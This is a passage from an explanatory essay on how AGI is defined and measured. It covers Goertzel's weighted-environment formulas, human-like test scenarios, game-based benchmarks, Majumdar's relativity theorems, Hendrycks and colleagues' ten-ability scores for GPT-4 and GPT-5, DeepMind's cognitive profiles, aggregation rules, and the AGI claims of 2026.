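Here *ν*(*μ*) is the weight of environment *μ*, and *γ*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of goal *g* in that environment. The same kitchen can appear with the goal of cooking dinner and again with the goal of cleaning up. *V* is the agent's expected success at the goal over a period *T*. The factor *τ* is 1 if the length of that period, |*T*|, is suitable for judging the goal, and 0 if it isn't. For example, an evening is long enough to judge whether someone can cook dinner, but not whether they can bring up a child. The sum runs over all environments, goals and periods.

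Someone who wanted a human-like measure could base the weights *ν* and *γ* on how often people face each situation instead of on simplicity. This can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin-guessing game with *K* = 2 and a market stall with *K* = 5. Agent A earns 1.0 in the game and 0.2 at the stall, while agent B earns 0.6 and 1.0. The table shows their totals under three sets of weights.

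| Basis for the weights | Weight of game | Weight of stall | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simplicity | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.256 | 0.181 |
| Human-like | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Simplicity, with the two *K* values swapped | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.269 |

Agent A wins under the simplicity weights, but agent B wins by a wide margin under the human-like ones. Agent B also wins in the last row, which represents a reference machine on which the stall has the shorter program. A leads by 0.4 in the game and B leads by 0.8 at the stall, so A wins overall only if the game counts more than twice as much as the stall. Under simplicity weights, this requires the game's program to be more than one bit shorter than the stall's.

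Goertzel also proposed a version that takes computing resources into account, efficient pragmatic general intelligence:

Π_eff(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) *γ*(*g*, *μ*) *τ*(*g*, *μ*, |*T*|) (*η*(*Q*) / *Q*) *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*, *T*).

Here *Q* is an amount of computing resources, *η*(*Q*) is the probability that the agent uses that amount on the goal, and the sum also runs over all values of *Q*. An agent that achieves 0.9 with ten units of resources contributes 0.09, and one that achieves 0.6 with two units contributes 0.3.

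Legg and Hutter think resources don't belong in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would consider it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Dividing by *Q* also has the odd effect that an agent that achieves almost nothing can score very well if its resource use is even lower. In 2021, Goertzel mentioned another approach, which treats low resource use as a separate objective to balance against success. Definitions of AGI also differ on whether to count resources. Katja Grace's surveys asked about machines that do every task more cheaply than people, while Legg's later definition of AGI doesn't mention cost.

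The 2021 paper also defines an agent's breadth as entropy, which here measures how evenly the agent's success is spread across situations. An agent whose success is spread evenly over eight equally weighted situations has a breadth of 3 bits, and an agent that succeeds in only one has a breadth of zero. An agent that does equally badly in all eight also gets 3 bits, because the formula depends only on how success is distributed. Unlike Google DeepMind's definition of generality, this one has no performance threshold.

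### What human-like environments contain

Goertzel's formula doesn't specify which environments are human-like. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) had suggested treating things as simple if agents with bodies could easily communicate them to one another. "Bring me the red cup" would be a simple goal by this standard, because a few words and a pointing finger convey it, even though a program simulating the cup, the room and the light would be very long.

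*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes human-like environments in words instead. It grew out of a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, and Goertzel was one of its twelve contributors. It lists eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that a test of AGI should involve, adapted from an earlier list by the AI researchers Laird and Wray. The table illustrates these characteristics with the work of a baker.

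| Characteristic | Example from a bakery |
|---|---|
| The environment is complex, with diverse, structured objects that interact | The dough depends on the flour, the yeast and an oven whose parts can fail |
| The environment is dynamic and open | Bread keeps baking while the baker serves customers, and a supplier delivers an unfamiliar flour |
| Relevant regularities exist at several time scales | Crusts brown in minutes, dough rises over hours, and sales peak every December |
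| Other agents affect performance | An apprentice makes mistakes, and a rival cuts prices |
| Tasks can be complex, diverse and novel | The baker kneads dough, does the accounts and one day has to make a wedding cake |
| Interactions are complex and limited | The baker has two hands and cannot see inside a loaf |
| The agent's computing resources are limited | The baker has to decide what to do before the bread burns |
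| The agent's existence is long-term and continual | A batch of bad bread can cost the baker customers next year |

Chess has very little of this. A player faces an opponent and a clock, but the board has the same 64 squares in every game, and no new kind of piece appears. Adams and colleagues expected the eight characteristics to rule out most narrow systems. They also required that an AGI take on new tasks without reprogramming. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would have failed that requirement because it needed substantial reprogramming for insurance or call-center work. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of job.

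The list is too loose to supply numbers for *ν* and *γ*. Adams and colleagues wrote that a detailed formal description of the environments in which human intelligence develops "remains largely an unsolved problem". They offered seven scenarios instead of a formula. Each scenario combines an environment with a set of tasks. They encouraged researchers to choose tasks from a wide range of human competencies, so that the tests would not just reflect what a particular environment made easy.

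In the video game scenario, a system would have to learn many different games, including some that its developers had never seen. It would get only the picture and sound and use the ordinary controls, so it would have to work out the rules by experimenting. The games could range from Pong, or something even simpler, to three-dimensional adventures such as *Tomb Raider*. Examiners would record its scores and how long it took to learn.

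Another scenario places a robot or a simulated character in a preschool, with blocks to build with, balls to throw and a circle of chairs where people talk to it. Examiners could adapt the tests that psychologists already use with young children. The system should show abilities similar to a child's, but it need not imitate a child exactly. Alan Turing made a related proposal in 1950, to build a program that simulated a child's mind rather than an adult's.

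In a third scenario, a system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books in which the drawings tell much of the story. Later it would also have to judge whether a text was fair and what its author was trying to do. This scenario is the cheapest of the three to run, but it is further from everyday life than the preschool. Adams and colleagues admit that the environment isn't directly dynamic, though the system has to reason about the changing world in the stories, and that the tasks are new only to the system. For a model trained on much of the internet, the tasks may not be new at all, since the books and assessments could be in its training data.

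### Games that people make for people

The video-game scenario has had the most direct successors. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) pointed out that Legg and Hutter's definition still works as a measure of intelligence with a smaller set of environments, and compared this restriction to Goertzel's approach. In *AI GameStore* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues proposed a set of environments based on the games people play. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released the same year, consists of unfamiliar games.

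Ying and colleagues would test machines on "all conceivable human games", meaning games that people design for other people. They would weight each game by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. Universal weightings would instead give most of the weight to games that nobody would ever build or enjoy. In Goertzel's terms, they base *ν* on human culture. They argue that people have always used games to prepare for life, and that games together therefore cover nearly every human skill, from planning a campaign to reading other people's intentions.

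To try the idea out, Ying and colleagues sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC games store Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model helped select games that people could play within a few minutes and without much of the specialized knowledge that a game like poker requires. Another model wrote simplified versions of 100 of them, which people tested and helped correct. Each new game took about half an hour to produce. The researchers keep 90 percent of the games private so that developers cannot train models on them.

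The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model studied recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next moves. On a scale where the median person scored 100, the best model averaged 8.5. The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

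The average of 8.5 combines two very different kinds of result. On 30 to 40 percent of the games, the models scored below 1 percent of the human median, while on most of the others they scored 10 to 30 percent. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low scores, and counted every score below 1 as 1. Under this rule, a model that scored 20 on 65 percent of the games and zero on the rest would average 7.0. If the minimum were 0.1, it would average 3.1. The models scored far below people either way, but the exact figure depends partly on the scoring rule. It also applies only to the models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

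These games have only some of the characteristics that Adams and colleagues wanted. They are varied and unfamiliar, and some require players to reason about other characters. But the selection process removed longer games, and a two-minute game cannot test whether a system learns from last month's mistakes. Popularity is also an imperfect guide to what matters in life, because people choose games for fun. Few would choose a game about checking invoices, although many people spend their working days checking them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their first set covers only casual digital games, a small part of what they want to test.

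### The objection that humans are not general

One objection to a measure based on human-like environments is that it measures a particular kind of specialization. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy summed up this view in the title of a 2020 paper, *Human ≠ AGI*. Goertzel and Pennachin had made the same point in 2007. Legg and Hutter also wondered whether people would score much higher on universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses.

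Human vision is also highly specialized. Suppose someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way. The pictures would contain as much information as before, and a program that made no assumptions about which pixels belonged together could learn to recognize faces in them as well as in the originals. People would see only noise, because their visual system relies on neighboring points belonging to the same object, as they usually do in the world where it evolved.

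Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, ask in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) whether humans are truly general, and conclude that AGI is a flawed goal even in its most coherent form. They want AI to specialize and become superhuman in its specialties. Their alternative goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed people at "anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. This moves the emphasis from what a system can already do to what it can learn. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, so the new goal needs a weighting of tasks, as AGI does.

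Angshul Majumdar turns the dependence on tasks into a formal argument. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time and memory. To qualify, a system must satisfy nine conditions. Five of them require it to

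- succeed on most tasks drawn from the distribution,
- adapt to a new task within a limited number of attempts,
- do better on fresh tasks after practicing on others,
- combine skills it has already shown separately, and
- cope with small changes to a task.

The other four concern whether a system pursues goals without being reprogrammed, benefits from tools, accurately judges its own chances of success, and respects constraints such as safety rules.

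Majumdar proves that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. If a system scores higher on one task than on another, and the pass marks are set between the two scores, it passes when all the weight is on the first task and fails when all the weight is on the second. A related theorem states that a system's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. A system that had to qualify under every distribution would therefore need to pass every task, which no person could do.

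Majumdar's next result concerns small changes in the distribution of tasks. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail on 5 percent of tasks. Moving enough weight onto any task the system fails will push its failure rate above that limit. How much weight must move depends on how close the system already is to the limit. A system that fails on 4 percent of tasks would lose its status after a shift of just over 1 percent, while one that fails on none of the current tasks would lose it only after a shift of more than 5 percent. Majumdar calls the necessary change arbitrarily small, which is true only for a system already at the limit. In a companion theorem, Majumdar claims that robustness fails as soon as a change to the tasks causes any serious drop in performance. The proof works only if the definition tolerates no such drops, but Majumdar's own robustness condition allows some.

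Another theorem limits how much a system's average score on its practice tasks can differ from its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution. The limit is √(2*I*/*n*), where *n* is the number of practice tasks and *I* measures how much information about them the system has absorbed. With 10,000 tasks and an *I* of 50, for example, the expected gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem limits how misleading practice scores can be, rather than limiting transfer as Majumdar suggests, so it gives some reason to trust tests with many tasks.

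Majumdar argues that no program can reliably decide whether a system is an AGI, even when the distribution of tasks is fixed. He bases this on Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a certain property, unless all programs have that property or none do. He assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that a computer can simulate their interaction, and that some systems qualify as AGI while others don't. He concludes that a system cannot certify its own generality either, and that plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-posed if they depend on such certification.

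Rice's theorem is a much weaker obstacle than it sounds. It also rules out a program that can always tell whether other programs will ever print the letter "e", yet programmers often know what a particular program will print. The theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's definition limits an agent's time. If the tasks are finite in number and length, an examiner could in principle run the agent on all of them and add up the scores. With a larger set of tasks, the examiner could use a random sample to estimate the score with a known margin of error, as researchers already do when they evaluate AI systems.

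It remains true that "general" has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, but supporters of a human-based definition can accept this. Adams and colleagues described human intelligence as a strong general capability biased toward the environments in which it develops, neither completely general nor highly specialized. A definition of AGI as matching people across the breadth of human cognition requires the same bias. It does not require a machine to recognize faces in scrambled photographs or succeed in every world a computer could simulate. Majumdar also leaves room for this answer, since he calls claims about AGI that don't specify the tasks undefined rather than false.

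Accepting the point makes the definition more modest but easier to use. Researchers can draw tasks from human life, give them to people and machines, and see who does better. They can also repeat the comparison with different weights on the tasks to check how much the result depends on the sample. If a machine does better than people at casual games but worse at running a bakery for a year, whether it qualifies as an AGI depends on how much weight each task gets. The sample also needs a date, because human environments change. Office work in 2026 often includes checking what an AI system has written, a task that hardly existed when Adams and colleagues drew up their scenarios.

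## How general cognition is divided into abilities and scored

People do too many different tasks for anyone to test a machine on all of them. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure human intelligence, so they test a small number of abilities, such as memory and reasoning, that people use in nearly everything they do. Two groups of AI researchers have proposed measuring AGI this way. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divided cognition into ten abilities and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and its later GPT-5 at 57 percent. Burnell and colleagues divided it into ten somewhat different faculties and described how to compare a machine with a sample of people on each one, but did not score any systems.

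### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from more than a century of test results. The theory is named after three of those psychologists, Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Suppose researchers give a thousand people four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and pattern puzzles. People with large vocabularies usually know a lot of facts, and people who are good at number series are usually good at pattern puzzles, but the link between vocabulary and pattern puzzles is weaker. The researchers could explain this with two factors, one for acquired knowledge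 and one for reasoning. They assume that a person's score on each test is

*x* = *λf* + *e*,

where *f* is the person's level of the factor, *λ* is how heavily the test depends on that factor, and *e* covers luck and anything peculiar to the test. On a standard scale, the correlation between two tests of the same factor is the product of their *λ* values. If vocabulary and general knowledge both have a *λ* of 0.9, they correlate at 0.81. If the two factors correlate at 0.6 and pattern puzzles also have a *λ* of 0.9, then vocabulary and pattern puzzles correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.49. In practice researchers start with the correlations and work backward to the factors.

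Because the factors themselves correlate, researchers can repeat the analysis on them and find a more general factor. CHC theory has three levels. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. The middle level contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they build up through learning. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze. Research on aging gives some separate support for these distinctions. Fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life than crystallized knowledge (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*), which would be odd if the two were a single ability.

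### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

In Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to the AGI score. A score of 100 percent means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems from a school competition | 4 | 10 |
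| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil for one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
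| Speed | Say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores, from October 2025, show what researchers call a jagged profile, with some abilities far above human level and others far below it. GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but could not store new memories.

The framework is a list of tasks, with no fixed set of questions. People can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and different graders may arrive at different totals. Many of the tasks still have a pass mark. A system earns both points for arithmetic if it answers more than 95 percent of the word problems in GSM8K correctly. To earn the point for adaptation, it must make fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. For one of the memory points, examiners show the system a 3,000-word story and,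 after it has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, ask about the plot in a new session.

The pass marks correspond to different levels of ability, not to one consistent "well-educated adult". A system earns its science points with top grades in American Advanced Placement exams, which only about a fifth of test takers achieve. Full marks on pattern puzzles require the 90th percentile, but the speed tests only require the speed of the average well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, so most graduates would lose points. Nobody knows how many, because no sample of people has taken the whole set. Burnell and colleagues similarly complain that earlier attempts to measure AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. A score of 57 percent therefore doesn't mean that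 GPT-5 is 57 percent as capable as an ordinary educated person.

Pass marks also hide progress. A system gets four points for avoiding made-up facts if it invents answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions on the SimpleQA test, and otherwise gets none. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30 percent. A model that cut this to 6 percent would be far more trustworthy but would still get no points. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-5 got 70.8 percent, up from 43.8 for an older model, GPT-4o. People average 88.9. The pass mark is 80, so none of that improvement appears in the total.

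The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and estimates for newer models are informal. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expects GPT-5.4 in a harness to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. Todd also suspects that even 100 percent would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to test. In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

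### Capability contortions

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, yet programmers could use models like it on the same project day after day by loading the project's code into the context window at the start of each session. The context window is the text a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that a strong ability (here, working memory for text) covers for a weak one (long-term memory).

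A long context can substitute for long-term memory only for a while. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and they can overload the mechanism a model uses to pick out the relevant parts. They also have limited room. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would read enough to fill a 750,000-word context window in a little over six days, while employers expect new employees to remember their first week's training for years.

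Developers often let a model look facts up before it answers, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this another contortion because it hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own conversations and experiences. A database of published facts helps only with the first.

People also compensate for weak abilities. A doctor with a poor memory can keep excellent notes, and her patients may never notice. The objection to contortions is strongest where it concerns performance, because a system that relies on a context window will fail at work that takes months. If a machine's notes served it as well as a memory for as long as the job lasted, the only remaining objection would be to how the machine works. Burnell and colleagues would disregard that objection, since their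 framework measures what a system can accomplish, regardless of how.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to block contortions by testing memory in a new session with outside tools such as web search turned off. Their rules leave unclear whether a notes file that a harness keeps for its model counts as an outside tool or as part of the system's memory. Such a file would make it easy to recall a phone number or a customer's preferred sign-off, but some other tasks would remain difficult, such as recognizing a voice from two days earlier or redrawing a circuit diagram.

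### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues begin with eight faculties that they regard as the building blocks of cognition. A waiter on a busy evening uses all of them. He hears an order (perception) and repeats it back (generation) while ignoring the noise from the next table (attention). He learned a new menu that afternoon (learning) and remembers who ordered the soup (memory). Since pesto usually contains nuts, he concludes that a guest with a nut allergy should avoid it (reasoning). He writes down long orders because he knows he would forget them (metacognition), and he plans his route so that he needs only one trip to the kitchen (executive functions).

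Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of the others. The waiter uses problem solving when the fish runs out and he thinks of something else the kitchen can make. He uses social cognition when he notices that a couple would prefer privacy. Burnell and colleagues test these two faculties separately because a system might have all the others but combine them badly.

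This list draws on brain imaging, laboratory experiments, computer models and studies of patients, as well as psychological tests. It treats metacognition and attention as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give neither a separate score. Hendrycks and colleagues also spread social skills over several abilities, with theory of mind under reasoning and the recognition of facial expressions under vision. Speed makes up a tenth of their total score. Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would instead measure it alongside every faculty. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, a division that may be peculiar to the brain.

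To score a system, examiners would give it a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, which should vary in format and in how hard people find them. They would then compare its results with those of the sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms, and the ten scores make up its cognitive profile.

The simplest way to get one score per faculty is to combine the results of its tasks. Burnell and colleagues also suggest item-response theory, which allows for the fact that some questions are harder than others. In its simplest version, the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly is

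*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the test taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. Statisticians choose the values of *θ* and *b* that best fit everyone's answers. Two systems that each get 60 percent of the questions right on different tests can then receive different scores if one of the tests was harder. Language models add a complication, because the same model may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Examiners therefore need to repeat the tests and report a margin of error.

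The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe imaginary systems. The first falls below the human median on at least one faculty, the second is above the median on all ten, and the third outperforms everyone in the sample on all ten. Profiling real systems required tests that did not yet exist, since good ones were scarce for five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In the same month, Google DeepMind opened a $200,000 competition to design tests for these five, with submissions due in April.

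### Averages, minimums and the rules between them

Turning a profile of ten numbers into a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is an AGI requires a rule, and the choice of rule can change the answer. For example, a system that outperforms 90 percent of people on nine faculties and 40 percent on the tenth has an average of 85, which sounds well above human level. But it fails a rule that requires it to reach the median on every faculty.

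Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Fourati's alternative uses the generalized mean of the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *p* controls how far a high score can offset a low one. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the results are 50, 30, 18 and 10. Fourati proposes averaging *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so that no single value decides the result.

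The table applies these rules to the published scores, with each ability rescaled from 0 to 100. The last column shows the results if GPT-5 scored 30 for memory storage and its other scores stayed the same. Fourati also considers this change.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 for memory storage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary average | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 | 54 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
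| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 30 |

A modest memory score would raise GPT-5's average by only 3 points but would raise its geometric mean from zero to 54. Under the stricter scoring rules, overall scores improve almost entirely through gains in the weakest ability.

Fourati's figure of 24 depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. With a floor of 1 percent, the geometric mean would be about 39, and Fourati's measure would rise to about 36. (Fourati also uses a total score of 58 percent for GPT-5, not 57.) To support the measure, Fourati notes that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, and that GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6 percent on another difficult benchmark. But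 percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and an easier reasoning test could have matched the ordinary average just as well.

The main argument for a strict rule is that abilities depend on one another. Fourati compares a mind to an engineered system limited by its weakest part, and cites evidence that poor working memory holds back reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott likewise write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". The argument is persuasive for memory storage, since a worker who forgot everything overnight could hold very few jobs, but it is much less persuasive for some other abilities on the list. A well-educated adult who was born deaf might score close to zero for auditory processing. The lowest-score rule would then put that person level with GPT-4, and the geometric mean would also be very low, even though deaf people clearly have general intelligence.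 Anyone proposing a strict rule therefore needs to show separately why each ability it treats as essential is essential.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that their total could mislead, since a system could score 90 percent and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Their definition of AGI is also stricter than the averaging suggests. Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so a system can reach 100 percent only by getting full marks on all ten, and every rule in the table then gives the same answer. The choice of rule matters when people ask how close a system is or use a lower threshold. Khoja's forecast, for instance, is for a score above 95 percent, which a system could reach with 51 percent for memory storage if it was perfect at everything else.

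### Whether tests made for people work on machines

Factor analysis shows how people differ, so it is an uncertain guide to what a machine needs. An ability that everyone has equally does not affect the correlations between test scores. If everyone in a study could recognize their own mother, a test of that skill would give them all the same score and could not contribute to any factor. A list of abilities based on differences among people may therefore omit things that every healthy adult can do but a machine cannot.

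Machines can also be strong in one ability and weak in another even when the two go together in people. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but none for reasoning. GPT-5's weaknesses depend more on the kind of input than on the human ability being tested. In working memory, it got both points for text, one out of four for images and neither point for sound. Of the 43 points it lost, 16 were for visual processing, auditory processing, and working memory for images, sounds or combinations of them. A list of factors derived from the behavior of such models might well begin with text, images and sound instead of memory, reasoning and knowledge.

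Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. People who do well on reasoning tests tend to do well on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this need not hold for AI systems. They therefore do not treat reasoning as a stand-in for intelligence as a whole, and they weight every ability equally to show that they take no view on which matters most. They also cite research that found that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used in training. This is some evidence of a common factor in machines, though it may only show that developers who spend more get models that are better at most things.

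Weighting abilities equally is less neutral than it seems, because the overall score depends on where one ability ends and the next begins. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count as three abilities, and GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points on them. Counting those three as one ability would lower GPT-5's average to 47 percent, while instead combining the storage and retrieval of long-term memories would raise it to 61 percent. CHC theory justifies the divisions for people, but whether they are justified for machines is in doubt.

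Despite these objections, a list of human abilities is a sensible checklist if AGI means matching people across the breadth of their cognition, whatever the internal structure of the machine. A psychologist can learn a good deal about a person from an hour of puzzles because human abilities correlate so reliably, but researchers cannot generalize this way from a short test of a machine. To find out whether it can plan a conference or comfort a child, they have to test it on those tasks. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects real work, and that tests of faculties cannot replace trials of a system in the job it will do.

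The same test may also measure different things in a person and a machine. Psychologists test reasoning with pattern puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices, since nearly everyone who takes them can see the patterns clearly. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. An engineer also found that models did much worse on the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a related benchmark, when the same puzzles were larger. For these models, a low score mostly reflects poor vision. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore give the Raven's puzzles both as written descriptions and as pictures, with each form worth two points.

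High scores can mislead in the same way. A person reading a page must first make out the letters, while a language model receives the text directly, which Burnell and colleagues describe as an easier version of reading. Drawing a realistic picture takes a person years of practice, but an image generator does it in one computation. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their image tasks have no direct human equivalent, and include them as a rough measure of imagination. More broadly, they argue that doing well on a benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient for having an ability, so graders should look beyond it. But for arithmetic, deduction and several school subjects, their pass marks require only that a system reach a stated exam or benchmark score and pass checks for memorization and robustness.

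Those checks matter because many of the benchmarks are public, so the questions may have been in a model's training data. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), people who study for an exam come to understand the subject, whereas optimizing an AI system for a test only makes it better at that test. This is too sweeping, since practice on one kind of problem can help a model with others, but it explains why an exam result is weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. Inflated scores probably make profiles look more jagged than they are, because public exams count most in knowledge and mathematics, where GPT-5 scored highest, while the memory tests use newly invented stories and names.

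Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to see whether the score drops, and they keep their own pattern puzzles private. Google DeepMind applied the same idea on a larger scale in Humanity's First Exam, released on November 24, 2026. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 sets of simple problems, such as counting blocks on a table, each with an original and three variations in the wording, objects or layout. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent for getting them right every time. That is far better than the profile of a year earlier might suggest, but counting blocks and reading signs covers little of what Burnell and colleagues want to measure.

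Both frameworks mostly leave out the body. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That line is hard to draw consistently, since they award points for a natural-sounding voice and for moving a mouse pointer quickly. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in the ability they call generation, but they leave touch and smell for later versions and say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. If Hendrycks and colleagues added bodily skill as an eleventh ability and scored it zero, GPT-5's average would fall from 57 to 52 percent.

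Excluding physical skills is reasonable in a definition of cognition. People who are paralyzed can think as well as anyone, and a machine should not fail because it has no hands. But a system with a perfect score might still be unable to cook a meal or fix a tap. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

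## What the definitions say about the systems of 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out that neither man had named a definition Astra met or a test it had passed.

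### The September claims

Brockman presented his claim as a personal judgment, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), and that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this model. He stressed that Astra can operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took him to mean that Astra itself qualifies as AGI.

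OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how close they were to AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the GPT-6 release, reports that one executive predicted AGI by the end of the year, another said they were 80 percent of the way there, and Brockman remarked that AGI was now more of a spiritual idea. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

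Huang had already declared AGI once that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion within five to twenty years. Fortune reported that Huang replied, "I think it's now," and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Few researchers accept that definition of AGI, since one popular product can make a company worth $1 billion without anyone using the full range of human cognition. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded on both occasions as if he were trying to sell more chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that investors were unmoved.

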